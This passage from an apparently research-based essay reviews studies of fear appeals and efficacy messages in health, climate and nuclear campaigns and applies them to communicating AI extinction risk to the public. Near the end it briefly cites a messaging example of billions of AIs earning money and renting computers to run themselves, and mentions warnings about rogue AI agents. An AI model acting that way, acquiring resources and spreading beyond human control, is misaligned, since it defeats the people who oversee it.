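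Only one of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín used reported varying self-efficacy information by itself, an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux (1987). Tannenbaum and colleagues list its results for four samples of 40 women. Telling the women they were at risk strengthened their intentions by 1.42 with no efficacy message, by 1.22 with both response-efficacy and self-efficacy messages, and by 0.75 with a response-efficacy message alone. With a self-efficacy message alone, the effect was −0.11. Neither theory predicts this order. In samples of 40, each figure could easily be wrong by 0.6, so the experiment can't show whether self-efficacy statements help.

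Bigsby and Albarracín also examined 19 comparisons in which researchers had varied efficacy within a frightening message. Response-efficacy information had an effect of 0.73 alone and 0.81 when combined with self-efficacy information. This difference was well within what chance would produce, so adding self-efficacy information had little detectable effect, but the 0.73 figure comes from only 340 people.

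### Is a threat without efficacy useless or harmful?

Researchers still disagree about the effects of messages that frighten people without giving them efficacy. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only "under specific, rare circumstances", and that people with low efficacy react defensively. According to Malouff's reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), Kok and colleagues held that no convincing experiment had shown fear appeals changing health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and that smokers, a common audience for such messages, doubt that they can quit.

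Tannenbaum and colleagues reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, from a weak one, that such appeals work less well. The average effect was 0.21 without an efficacy statement and 0.43 with one, which supports the weak hypothesis and counts against the strong one.

But people can have a sense of efficacy even when a message doesn't mention it. Bigsby and Albarracín quote Witte and Allen's view that people who receive no efficacy information fall back on experience and prior beliefs. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus probably knows already that a vaccine exists and that a nurse can give it to her. The average of 0.21 includes many such cases, so it doesn't test what the EPPM predicts for people who think nothing will help. Fiske saw no evidence that ordinary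 people expected their actions on nuclear war to have consequences, so a message that leaves out efficacy may well do nothing to raise their low sense of it.

The averages of 0.21 and 0.43 also come from different studies. Those with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in topic, audience or quality of writing, and any of these differences could have raised their average.

Peters and colleagues avoided both problems by including only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy. They found that each changed behaviour only when the other was high. This could explain why McClenney and Neiss found no advantage for an efficacy message over plain information, since their participants received the efficacy message without the frightening one.

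The two figures in the table are also weak evidence that threat alone does harm. Messages that combined high threat with high efficacy did 0.31 better than efficacy alone and 0.71 better than threat alone. If the figures are on the same scale, threat alone did about 0.40 worse than efficacy alone. Either efficacy alone helped a little, or threat alone did some damage, or both, and six studies are too few to say which.

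Tannenbaum and colleagues also list samples from 12 studies that are labelled by the strength of the efficacy message, which gives 13 pairs to compare within studies. In 11 of the pairs, the threat had a larger effect with the stronger efficacy message. The median effect of the threat was 0.76 with the stronger message and −0.04 with the weaker one. The largest pair comes from Wong and Cappella (2009), an experiment with antismoking messages and more than 500 people. The threat's effect on intentions was 0.81 when efficacy was high and −0.01 when it was low.

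This rough tally counts small and large studies equally, but it suggests that comparing different studies understates how much efficacy matters. It doesn't show that threats generally backfire, because a median of −0.04 is practically zero. The threat had a negative effect with the weaker message in eight of the pairs, but most of those effects were small. The clearest exception was an experiment by Smalec and Klingle (2000) on whether people with bulimia sought help. The effect on behaviour was −0.60 with low efficacy and 1.40 with high efficacy, though each figure came from only 22 people.

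Some of these low-efficacy messages cast doubt on the recommended action or on the reader's ability to take it. One warned readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. Another described breast self-examination as difficult and less effective at detecting cancer. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.23 for frightening messages that cast doubt on the action. For those that cast doubt on the reader's ability, the average was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Both averages would probably have been negative if open discouragement reliably turned fear against action. Few studies have used such messages, partly because many researchers think it unethical to lower people's sense of efficacy, so these averages are uncertain.

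Meta-analyses also disagree about whether threat and efficacy interact. De Hoog and colleagues (2007), whose results Bigsby and Albarracín reproduce, found interactions between threat and response efficacy of only 0.09 to 0.14, none significant. Witte and Allen found that people responded most defensively when strong fear appeals came with low-efficacy messages. That supports the EPPM's account of fear control, but a person can feel defensive about a message and still act on it later.

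Both sides can accept that a frightening message works better when people believe the recommended action will help. The evidence does not show that a frightening message without an efficacy statement usually backfires. It also does not show that such a message is safe with any audience, because researchers have tested people who feel hopeless least. The rise in antinuclear intentions after *The Day After* is consistent with the positive average effect of messages without efficacy statements, though many viewers had also heard about a nuclear freeze or the government's policy.

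### Why do efficacy beliefs look stronger than efficacy messages?

Kanofsky found a correlation of 0.31 between individual efficacy and antinuclear behaviour, and Darland found one of 0.50 between efficacy and activism. These correlations convert to *d* values of 0.65 and 1.15 by the usual formula. In Witte and Allen's meta-analysis, efficacy statements had effects of only 0.23 to 0.35 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A campaigner who relied on the surveys alone would therefore expect far too much from an efficacy message.

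Part of the gap comes from the conversion, which treats a correlation as a contrast between two equal groups whose beliefs lie two standard deviations apart, further than any leaflet moves people. If efficacy correlates at 0.40 with intentions, the whole correlation is causal, and a message raises efficacy by half a standard deviation, then intentions rise by 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 standard deviations, although the correlation converts to a *d* of 0.87. If political experience or past activism accounts for half of the correlation, the gain falls to 0.10.

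The fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled also raised fear more than they changed outcomes. They raised fear by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it, but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations.

Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that an efficacy message may not raise people's perceived efficacy when it is already high, and that the self-efficacy messages in these experiments may have been too weak. A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which they cite, separated interventions by whether they had changed people's beliefs. Interventions that raised response efficacy alone had an effect of 0.38, and those that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98.

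Self-efficacy may therefore matter a good deal when it changes, even if telling people that they can do something seldom changes it. Balla and Hagger mention successful practice as another way to raise it. But the two figures come from only eight and seven comparisons, and interventions that change both beliefs may simply be longer or better designed.

The experiments that varied efficacy produced effects of 0.73 and 0.81, which seem to contradict all this because they are as large as many of the surveys would suggest. But some of those experiments compared a message that the action works with a message that it doesn't, which pushes the two groups' beliefs in opposite directions. A campaigner who adds a hopeful paragraph to a leaflet that never mentioned efficacy should expect a smaller gain.

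### Health is not politics

About 80 percent of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled concerned health. Only 11 concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 13 such samples, with an average effect of 0.24 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.45). Even these samples can't be treated as tests of political action, because an environmental message may ask people to change what they buy. Experiments on climate change are closer to the nuclear case.

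An early experiment in the larger collection, by Powell (1965), compared threats to the listener, to the family and to the nation. The more frightening message moved attitudes by 0.84 when the threat was to the family, by −0.52 when it was to the listener and by 0.01 when it was to the nation. Each figure came from fewer than 30 people and could be wrong by about 0.8, so the results at most weakly suggest that danger to a whole country is too impersonal to persuade people.

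Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing. If the same holds in politics, a frightening message should be better at getting someone to sign a petition than to attend monthly meetings. But the two averages come from different studies, so the type of action may not be what caused the difference.

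Even in health research, there is little evidence about how fear appeals affect what people do, as opposed to what they say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

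It is also easier to explain convincingly how a vaccine works than how a letter to Congress would work, because the letter's effect depends on what many other people do. None of these meta-analyses shows that a paragraph of text can persuade people that such a letter would be effective.

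## Do threat and efficacy messages produce political action on other issues?

Experiments on other shared problems give better evidence than health studies about whether a message can get people to write to a politician. Researchers have run such experiments on abortion rights and, on a much larger scale, on climate change.

### Fundraising letters about abortion

In *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, Miller and Krosnick (2004) reported an experiment with real fundraising letters from the Ohio branch of NARAL, a lobbying group for abortion rights. They sent one of three versions, chosen at random, to each of 9,000 women in one county who were registered Democrats but did not belong to the group. All three versions asked for money and included a postcard urging President Clinton to support abortion rights, which the reader could sign and return for delivery.

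The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were working to ban nearly all abortions. The opportunity letter added that powerful members were working to remove existing restrictions. The control letter included neither statement. The post office returned 1,322 letters, so presumably about 2,560 of each version arrived.

| Letter | Gifts | Signed postcards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
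| Threat | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased gifts and opportunity increased postcards, but the evidence for both claims is thin. They accepted one-tailed p-values below 0.10, which is four times as lenient as the usual standard. The threat letter brought in 11 gifts and the control letter 6. If the two letters had worked equally well, the threat letter would still have brought in at least 11 of the 17 gifts by chance about one time in six. It also brought in only one more gift than the opportunity letter, so there is little evidence that threat raises more money than opportunity. NARAL would have had to deliver about 13,000 letters of each kind to reliably detect a rise in the gift rate from 0.23 to 0.43 percent.

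Miller and Krosnick had expected threat to produce the most postcards, but it produced the fewest. They suggested afterwards that readers had picked whichever action suited the situation. Congress can override a president's veto, so a reader who fears a hostile Congress may prefer to pay for lobbyists. If friendly members are already pushing a bill, a sympathetic president can help it along, so a postcard seems more useful. In PMT terms, they were suggesting that the news about Congress changed the response efficacy of each action. The idea is appealing, but they sent no questionnaire, so they couldn't check what readers believed.

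All three letters also included efficacy appeals, which described NARAL's past victories and credited them to the support of "people like you". The experiment therefore tested adding a threat to a message that already offered an effective action, the combination that worked best in the health experiments. We can't learn from it how a threat affects somebody who thinks nothing will help. Even the control letter had some threat in it, since it opened by warning that safe abortions were harder to obtain than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*.

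These women were a hard audience because they had never given to NARAL, even though it had probably written to them many times. Miller and Krosnick thought repeated warnings might have produced "threat fatigue", and proposed that threats may recruit new members without keeping them active. They had no data on this, but the idea would fit the finding that fear appeals work better for things people do once than for things they must keep doing.

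### Protection motivation theory and climate change

*Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* (Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe, 2024) pooled seven online experiments involving 3,761 American adults. Participants rated how much climate change threatened them and how easy and effective it would be for them to address it, and said how likely they were to take various actions in the next six months. Some actions were personal, such as flying less, and others were political, such as writing to an elected official.

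The researchers analysed "deniers" and "acknowledgers" separately. Acknowledgers accepted both that the planet is warming and that human activity is the main cause. Everyone else counted as a denier, including people who think the warming is natural. The table shows how much higher intentions were, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of threat or efficacy, controlling for the other belief, politics and demographics.

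| Belief | Everyone | Deniers | Acknowledgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Efficacy | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

In the whole sample, threat predicted intentions at least as well as efficacy did, contrary to what the common summary of the nuclear studies would suggest. Its coefficient was smaller among acknowledgers. Frantz and colleagues suspected that many acknowledgers already rated the threat about as high as they could. If so, range restriction could explain some of the difference. Because the threat score averages severity and likelihood, it doesn't show which of the two mattered.

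Fifty-nine deniers gave the highest possible answer to every efficacy question, perhaps because they believed there was no problem to solve. Efficacy could not predict intentions within this group because the scores did not vary, which is an extreme case of range restriction. Their answers also show that people can score high on efficacy without having any confidence in political action.

Frantz and colleagues then tested whether threat and efficacy multiply. Among deniers, threat went with stronger intentions mainly when efficacy was also high, roughly as Rogers's original product rule predicts. Among acknowledgers the pattern reversed, with high efficacy partly making up for low threat, as it had for the smokers in Maddux and Rogers's experiment. Both interactions were statistically significant, but including them raised the share of variance explained by only 0.8 percentage points among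 deniers and 0.3 among acknowledgers, so a simple sum of threat and efficacy fits almost as well.

The researchers repeated their efficacy questions with "people in general" instead of "you", but including the answers raised the variance explained only from 46.2 to 46.8 percent. They had expected a larger increase, since nobody can stop climate change alone, and they wondered whether Americans are too individualistic to think in terms of "we". The wording may also explain the result. "People in general" suggests millions of separate households more than an organised campaign, so this was a weak test of collective efficacy.

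The messages had little effect. On average, those meant to raise people's sense of threat and those meant to raise their sense of efficacy each did so by 0.21 standard deviations. Neither kind detectably changed what people intended to do in the pooled data.

That result is less damaging to PMT than it sounds. If a message raises efficacy by 0.21 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of efficacy adds 0.33 to intentions, then intentions should rise by about 0.07 (0.21 × 0.33). A researcher would need more than 3,000 people in each group to detect so small a change, and Frantz and colleagues had 3,761 altogether. Their messages were also indirect. In one experiment, people read about how clean the air became in two Indian cities during the Covid lockdown, which gave them little reason to think a letter to Congress would work.

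People who received efficacy messages also rated the threat slightly lower than people in the other groups, although the differences were of borderline statistical significance. A problem may seem less alarming once you hear that it can be solved. If threat and efficacy each add to people's willingness to act, a hopeful message will lose some of its effect by reassuring them.

### Believing that an action works without taking it

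Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, compared 17 messages and exercises among 7,624 American adults. Some dealt directly with response efficacy. In one of these, people took a quiz on how much various actions would cut greenhouse gas emissions and then saw the correct answers. The response efficacy exercises reliably made people think the actions had more impact, but did not consistently make them more ready to act.

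Other approaches did better. People who imagined a future affected by climate change, or planned the steps towards a goal, became more willing to take individual and collective action. Participants who wrote about why climate news mattered to people they knew became more willing to share articles and petitions.

Response-efficacy information seemed to have a larger effect in the health experiments, perhaps because those actions protected the person who took them. A person who learns that giving up beef saves more carbon than recycling can still think, correctly, that giving it up herself will not noticeably change the climate.

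Information about one action can draw people away from another. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, researchers taught people about the lifestyle changes that cut emissions, and this reduced commitments to collective action, such as voting and protesting. The researchers gave no figures for the benefits of collective action because no robust estimates existed, and they thought such figures might have weakened or reversed the effect. Political campaigners constantly face this difficulty, since the actions they recommend are often the ones whose results are hardest to measure.

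A message's effect also depends on how much effort the action takes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues report an experiment in 63 countries. The most demanding behaviour they measured was a task that led to tree planting. No message increased it, including one that gave examples of collective action that had changed climate policy, and several reduced it. The message that most increased sharing of climate information on social media was designed to arouse negative emotions. A researcher who had measured only sharing would have recommended that message without learning that it did not increase the harder behaviour.

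### A test with letters and donations

The most useful experiment for political campaigners is Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. The researchers randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or to a video about tying knots. Afterwards, everyone could take real political action. They could write to their representative, knowing the researchers would deliver the letter, and donate money the researchers had supplied. They could also sign a petition, join a mailing list and make various promises.

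The researchers combined these into scores from 0 to 100. The public awareness score covered newsletters, sharing a video, and promises to talk about climate change and join a march. The political score covered the petition, the letter and a promise to support climate-friendly politicians. Part of a ten-point rise may therefore come from stronger promises, so it doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred took action.

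Goldwert and colleagues found that a message combining collective efficacy with the pleasures of taking part produced the largest increases in both public awareness advocacy (10 points, *d* = 0.30) and political advocacy (6 points, *d* = 0.16). It described successful campaigns, including the Sunrise Movement's work for the Inflation Reduction Act, and the happiness and connection with others that readers would gain by acting.

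The table compares it with six other messages. The last column gives the odds of writing a letter in favour of climate action relative to the control group, so 1 means the same odds.

| Main theme of the message | Public awareness | Political advocacy | Odds of a supportive letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | +10 | +6 | 1.22 |
| Purity of America's natural places | +8 | +5 | 1.16 |
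| Threat, injustice and efficacy | +6 | +4 | 1.17 |
| Growing anger about inaction | +6 | +4 | 1.17 |
| Protecting nature as patriotism | +5 | +4 | 1.26 |
| Threat to human health | +5 | +2 | 0.93 |
| How one person's actions can spread | +5 | +2 | 0.99 |

Chance could shift each score by about two points and each odds figure by about 0.15, so small differences between messages mean little.

The third message comes closest to what Fiske advised in the 1980s. It described rising seas, drought and extreme heat, stressed that the people least responsible would suffer most, and then said that collective action and innovation could prevent this. It produced more political advocacy and more letters than the control video. The message about health, which described the threat but said much less about solutions, did not clearly increase either. The message about how one person's actions can spread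 was entirely about efficacy, and it did not produce more letters. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to pair threat with action, but the three messages also differed in their topics, images and exercises, so the comparison doesn't clearly show whether threat and efficacy strengthen each other.

Goldwert and colleagues argued that efficacy works better with positive emotions than with negative ones. Their results support this for public awareness, where the hopeful efficacy message did four points better than the frightening one. For political advocacy the gap was only two points, and the two messages were about equally good at producing letters that supported climate action. Counting letters that did not support it as well, the frightening message did better, with odds of 1.20 against 1.07. The hopeful message therefore had an advantage in this experiment, but not in producing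 letters, which matter most to a campaign trying to influence Congress.

Exploratory analyses suggested that the hopeful message worked mostly by raising efficacy, and follow-up experiments suggested that the emotional benefits also contributed. The main experiment can't settle how the message worked, because participants rated their efficacy after deciding whether to act. Acting may therefore have shaped the ratings, as it may have in the surveys of antinuclear activists.

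### Anger and belonging

Researchers who study protest rarely explain it by efficacy alone. Kause and colleagues point nuclear researchers to a 2021 synthesis by Agostini and van Zomeren, which examined four motivations for collective action and the structural constraints on it. Goldwert and colleagues noted that different teams of climate researchers had traced collective action to social norms, group identification, distress, hope or collective efficacy, but had tested these explanations separately and on different kinds of action.

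In a rough comparison from their own experiment, telling people that 57 percent of Americans were angry about the country's inaction on climate change worked about as well as the message that paired threat with efficacy. An appeal to national identity, which described protecting nature as patriotic, produced more letters than any other message. Campaigners can apparently increase political action without saying much about whether it will succeed. This fits the earlier suspicion that some antinuclear activists acted from a sense of responsibility.

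Moral arguments also had some effect beyond a single survey session. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments recorded civic and political climate actions at a rate 34 percent higher than the control group. The difference looks smaller when measured in days, with the treatment group recording at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days and the control group on 16. These actions included reading and talking about climate change as well as joining a campaign.

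### How far to trust the climate results

The gains in the megastudy may be somewhat inflated, because people dropped out at different rates. About 73 percent of those who received the top message completed the questions about action, compared with 61 percent of the control group, who were given several minutes of material about knots. The people who stayed in each group may have differed in their interest in climate change or their patience. When the researchers analysed only those who had answered the final questions, and adjusted for age, party and other characteristics, the top message's gains fell from 10 and 6 points to 7 and 3. The remaining effect on political advocacy is modest.

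The hopeful efficacy message worked well among Democrats, but most of the messages had little effect on Republicans. The main exception was the appeal to purity, which raised financial advocacy among Republicans by 7 points. Perhaps most of these messages prompt people to act on opinions they already hold, as *The Day After* seems to have done, but do not win new supporters.

Nobody knows how long the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted the participants again two weeks later, and about a quarter replied. No message group differed detectably from the control group by then, but with so few replies the researchers could easily have missed a lasting difference.

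The effects of more intensive programmes may last longer. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, gave university students in the Netherlands six three-hour sessions on climate action, with stories of successful campaigns and introductions to local activists. Collective efficacy rose and was still higher three months later. The belief that change can start at the grassroots and spread also rose. Advocacy and activism increased relative to a control group, and the students whose belief in grassroots change grew most tended to increase their activism most.

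This is what we would expect if efficacy beliefs lead to action, but the evidence is weak. Castiglione and colleagues could not assign students at random, and only 58 of the 130 they recruited remained in the final sample. They excluded 29 students from the course group for attending fewer than three sessions, which probably left the most motivated students in that group. Meeting activists also gives students friends and invitations, so the course might have increased activism even if nobody's sense of efficacy had changed.

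### Where nuclear research stands now

Nuclear psychology has no comparable series of experiments. Kause and colleagues screened more than 18,000 search results to find their 256 articles, and named only three that had used PMT to predict activism, two from 1991 and one from 1996. One of the three, by Axelrod and Newton, examined behaviour in support of deterrence as well as disarmament. This matters because the theory has to explain why frightened people choose different remedies.

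Articles became more frequent again after 2020, but their subject had changed. Political scientists and specialists in international relations wrote most of the newer ones, typically asking whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons or support a particular policy. That research can show how firmly people reject nuclear war, but it provides much less evidence about what would make them write a letter or join a campaign to prevent one.

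The samples have grown over time, but only 57 of the articles used samples representative of the general population, while 70 relied on students. Most participants lived in the United States, with Britain a distant second. Most of the researchers (84 percent) had written just one of the articles, so few teams have stayed with the subject long enough to repeat their own experiments.

Ten articles used validated scales to measure action. Werner and Roy published one of these scales in 1985. Respondents report how often in the past four years they have done things like signing a petition or bringing up nuclear weapons in conversation. The scale counts activity on both sides of the issue, so a researcher can distinguish an active supporter of deterrence from someone who does nothing. But it relies on memory, and Kause and colleagues want future researchers to observe behaviour directly, as the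 climate researchers did with their letters.

They also found only four preregistered studies, in which the researchers had recorded their plans before collecting data. If McClenney and Neiss had preregistered their study, for example, readers could check whether they had predicted the difference they found between men and women.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave researchers a rare chance to study people during a sharp rise in the perceived risk of nuclear war. When Kause and colleagues searched the literature in early 2024, they found few articles on how the war had changed the public's responses.

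## How far do the nuclear findings carry over to AI risk?

Many Americans think AI could destroy humanity, but few treat it as a political priority. Fiske found a similar pattern for nuclear war. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

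A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not list it as a priority. That leaves about 2 percent of all voters who thought extinction likely and did list AI, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought it likely. Among everyone else, between 5 and 6 percent listed AI. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to make AI a priority.

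A voter can rank prices and health care above AI and still sign a petition about it, so the poll doesn't show that these people do nothing. But it raises the question psychologists asked about nuclear war in the 1980s. Whether their answers help depends on how similar people's beliefs are about the two dangers and their remedies.

### How bad, and how likely?

Estimates of how many people expect an AI catastrophe vary greatly with the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a September survey about concern for human survival. That same month, the firm Public First asked about the size of the risk in a poll for Politico, described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* is about technology in general.

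| Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Common Dreams | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Concern is a poor measure of perceived probability, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 5 percent still has good reason to be concerned. Poll results also depend on wording and timing. YouGov's question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, yet it produced a lower figure than Quinnipiac's question about AI alone. Quinnipiac polled after a burst of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised its figure.

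A poll's results can depend as much on how respondents are recruited as on what they are asked. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and left out every poll that anyone could sign up to take. Roser warns about such polls by citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

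The polls don't clearly show that people dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe far more than they disputed the probability of nuclear war. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Russian state news report, breaks down the results of the Politico poll. In that poll, 17 percent called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 percent saw a small one, 7 percent saw none, and the rest gave no answer. The first two groups make up the 63 percent in the table. Opinion on nuclear war was also widely spread in the 1983 Gallup poll.

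However, people's doubts about the two risks differ. In 1983 people knew that nuclear weapons existed and what one had done to Hiroshima, but they doubted whether governments would use them. With AI, many people also doubt that the technology could cause destruction on that scale. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) surveyed 4,800 Americans in June 2024. Respondents thought AI less capable of causing existential risks, such as human extinction, than immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They also thought the existential risks less likely to happen within ten years.

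More surprisingly, when Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it happened, people rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones. Perhaps they didn't picture extinction when they read the statements, or perhaps "significant" is too mild a word to separate a serious problem from the end of the world. Either way, information about severity may still make people see AI risk as more serious, whereas by 1983 most Americans already expected a nuclear war to kill them.

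Republicans may have the most room to become more concerned about AI. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But they may still resist a message, and most of the climate messages that Goldwert and colleagues tested had little effect on Republicans. Concern is also growing without any help from campaigners. In 2021, about twice as many Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI as said they were more excited than concerned. By 2026, Roser reported, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited.

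### Do people think anyone can control it?

Polls reveal more about whether Americans trust the people in charge of AI than about whether they think their own actions would matter. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent held that view and 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, far more than trusted either one. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

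In a May poll for CBS News (2026), most people reportedly doubted that the government would ensure that AI is used appropriately, and 78 percent thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. Many people also seem to think that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that most expected companies to develop superhuman AI anyway. Most still wanted slow development or a pause. The institute campaigns against the uncontrolled development of such systems, so it had an interest in that result.

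A person can think superhuman AI is inevitable without thinking catastrophe is. She may believe that good rules would make it safe but that Congress won't pass them. As with a nuclear freeze, believing that a campaign will work combines several beliefs. If she thinks safety standards would have a 60 percent chance of preventing a disaster and Congress has a 20 percent chance of adopting them, she should give the whole plan a 12 percent chance of working. Convincing her that the standards are 90 percent reliable raises this to 18 percent, while doubling her confidence in Congress raises it to 24 percent. These figures don't include any doubt about her own influence.

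Distrust could also help a campaign, since Marsh found it, along with a strong sense of political efficacy, among the people most ready to protest. Americans in 2026 are clearly distrustful, but polls on trust don't show how many have that sense of efficacy, because someone who distrusts Congress may think it ignores voters or may think it would give in to pressure.

### What messages about AI risk have done

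Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest of the available experiments, with 10,800 people in three studies during 2024. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the quality of the writing similar across topics, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

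The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Some critics had argued that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems that AI already causes. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the headlines reduced worry about these immediate harms, and they found no consistent fall.

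These results show that a few headlines can change beliefs about the threat, but not whether people changed their minds about how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledged that their five-point question might mix the two. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI and whether people signed it, but the article reports only the results for beliefs.

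An effect on action would have been hard to detect anyway. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, a rise of 0.28 points is 0.23 standard deviations. In the climate experiments by Frantz and colleagues, a rise of one standard deviation in threat went with a rise of 0.37 standard deviations in intention. At that rate, the headlines would strengthen intentions by 0.09 standard deviations, and a researcher would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. The first study had 3,000 people in four groups, an average of 750 per group.

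Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents to find out more directly what would mobilise people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see a connection between an extinction story and their own lives.

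The result deserves attention from anyone planning to open with extinction, but a message's potential to mobilise doesn't establish that readers will write a letter or donate. The result also doesn't show why the extinction messages did badly. Readers may have thought extinction improbable, felt helpless, or cared more about their children's screen use and their own wages. A campaigner would respond differently to each explanation.

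People newly mobilised by everyday harms from AI may not demand rules that also reduce the larger risks. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for such rules. That could happen, but *The Day After* made nuclear war more salient without changing which policies people preferred. A worker angry about automation may want retraining or a tax on AI companies, neither of which would make a powerful system easier to control.

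*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a story in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless because it has no survivor to root for and no part for the reader to play. This is close to what Lifton thought about the bomb and what the EPPM predicts. But the nuclear record suggests that campaigners can overcome this sense of powerlessness. The freeze movement grew around a threat of annihilation, and intentions to act rose after the film *The Day After*.

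The essay also cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years despite more publicity about extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the American polls, in which concern has risen. Differences in countries, questions or samples might explain the gap. Even if concern did fall, that would not show that the publicity caused it.

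Smaller tests mostly found that warnings work, but their designs make the size of the effect hard to judge. In Wilson's study, 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher wants, so when they say their views have changed, that is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

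*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, where the audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent in one evening. Adams and colleagues found that *The Day After* did not significantly change how likely Americans thought nuclear war was. The comparison favors the talk, because its audience had chosen to attend and may have included many people ready to agree. Even so, a shift of 20 percentage points suggests that some people's estimates change easily.

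A more frightening talk would also have raised a question of honesty, because it would not necessarily have made the Harvard audience's beliefs more accurate. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes such as extinction. The audience's estimate was already ten times that figure before anyone spoke. The survey predates today's systems, however, and experts may well be wrong.

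Messages about AI risk may have less effect on experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short pieces on AI safety and liked an extract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Their concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

How concretely a message describes the danger may also matter. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about another message test, recommends stories with a human face and comparisons that readers can easily imagine. One example is a "population" of billions of AIs that earn money and rent more computers to run on. This agrees with what Fiske reported about concrete images of nuclear war.

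### Tests of protection motivation theory on AI

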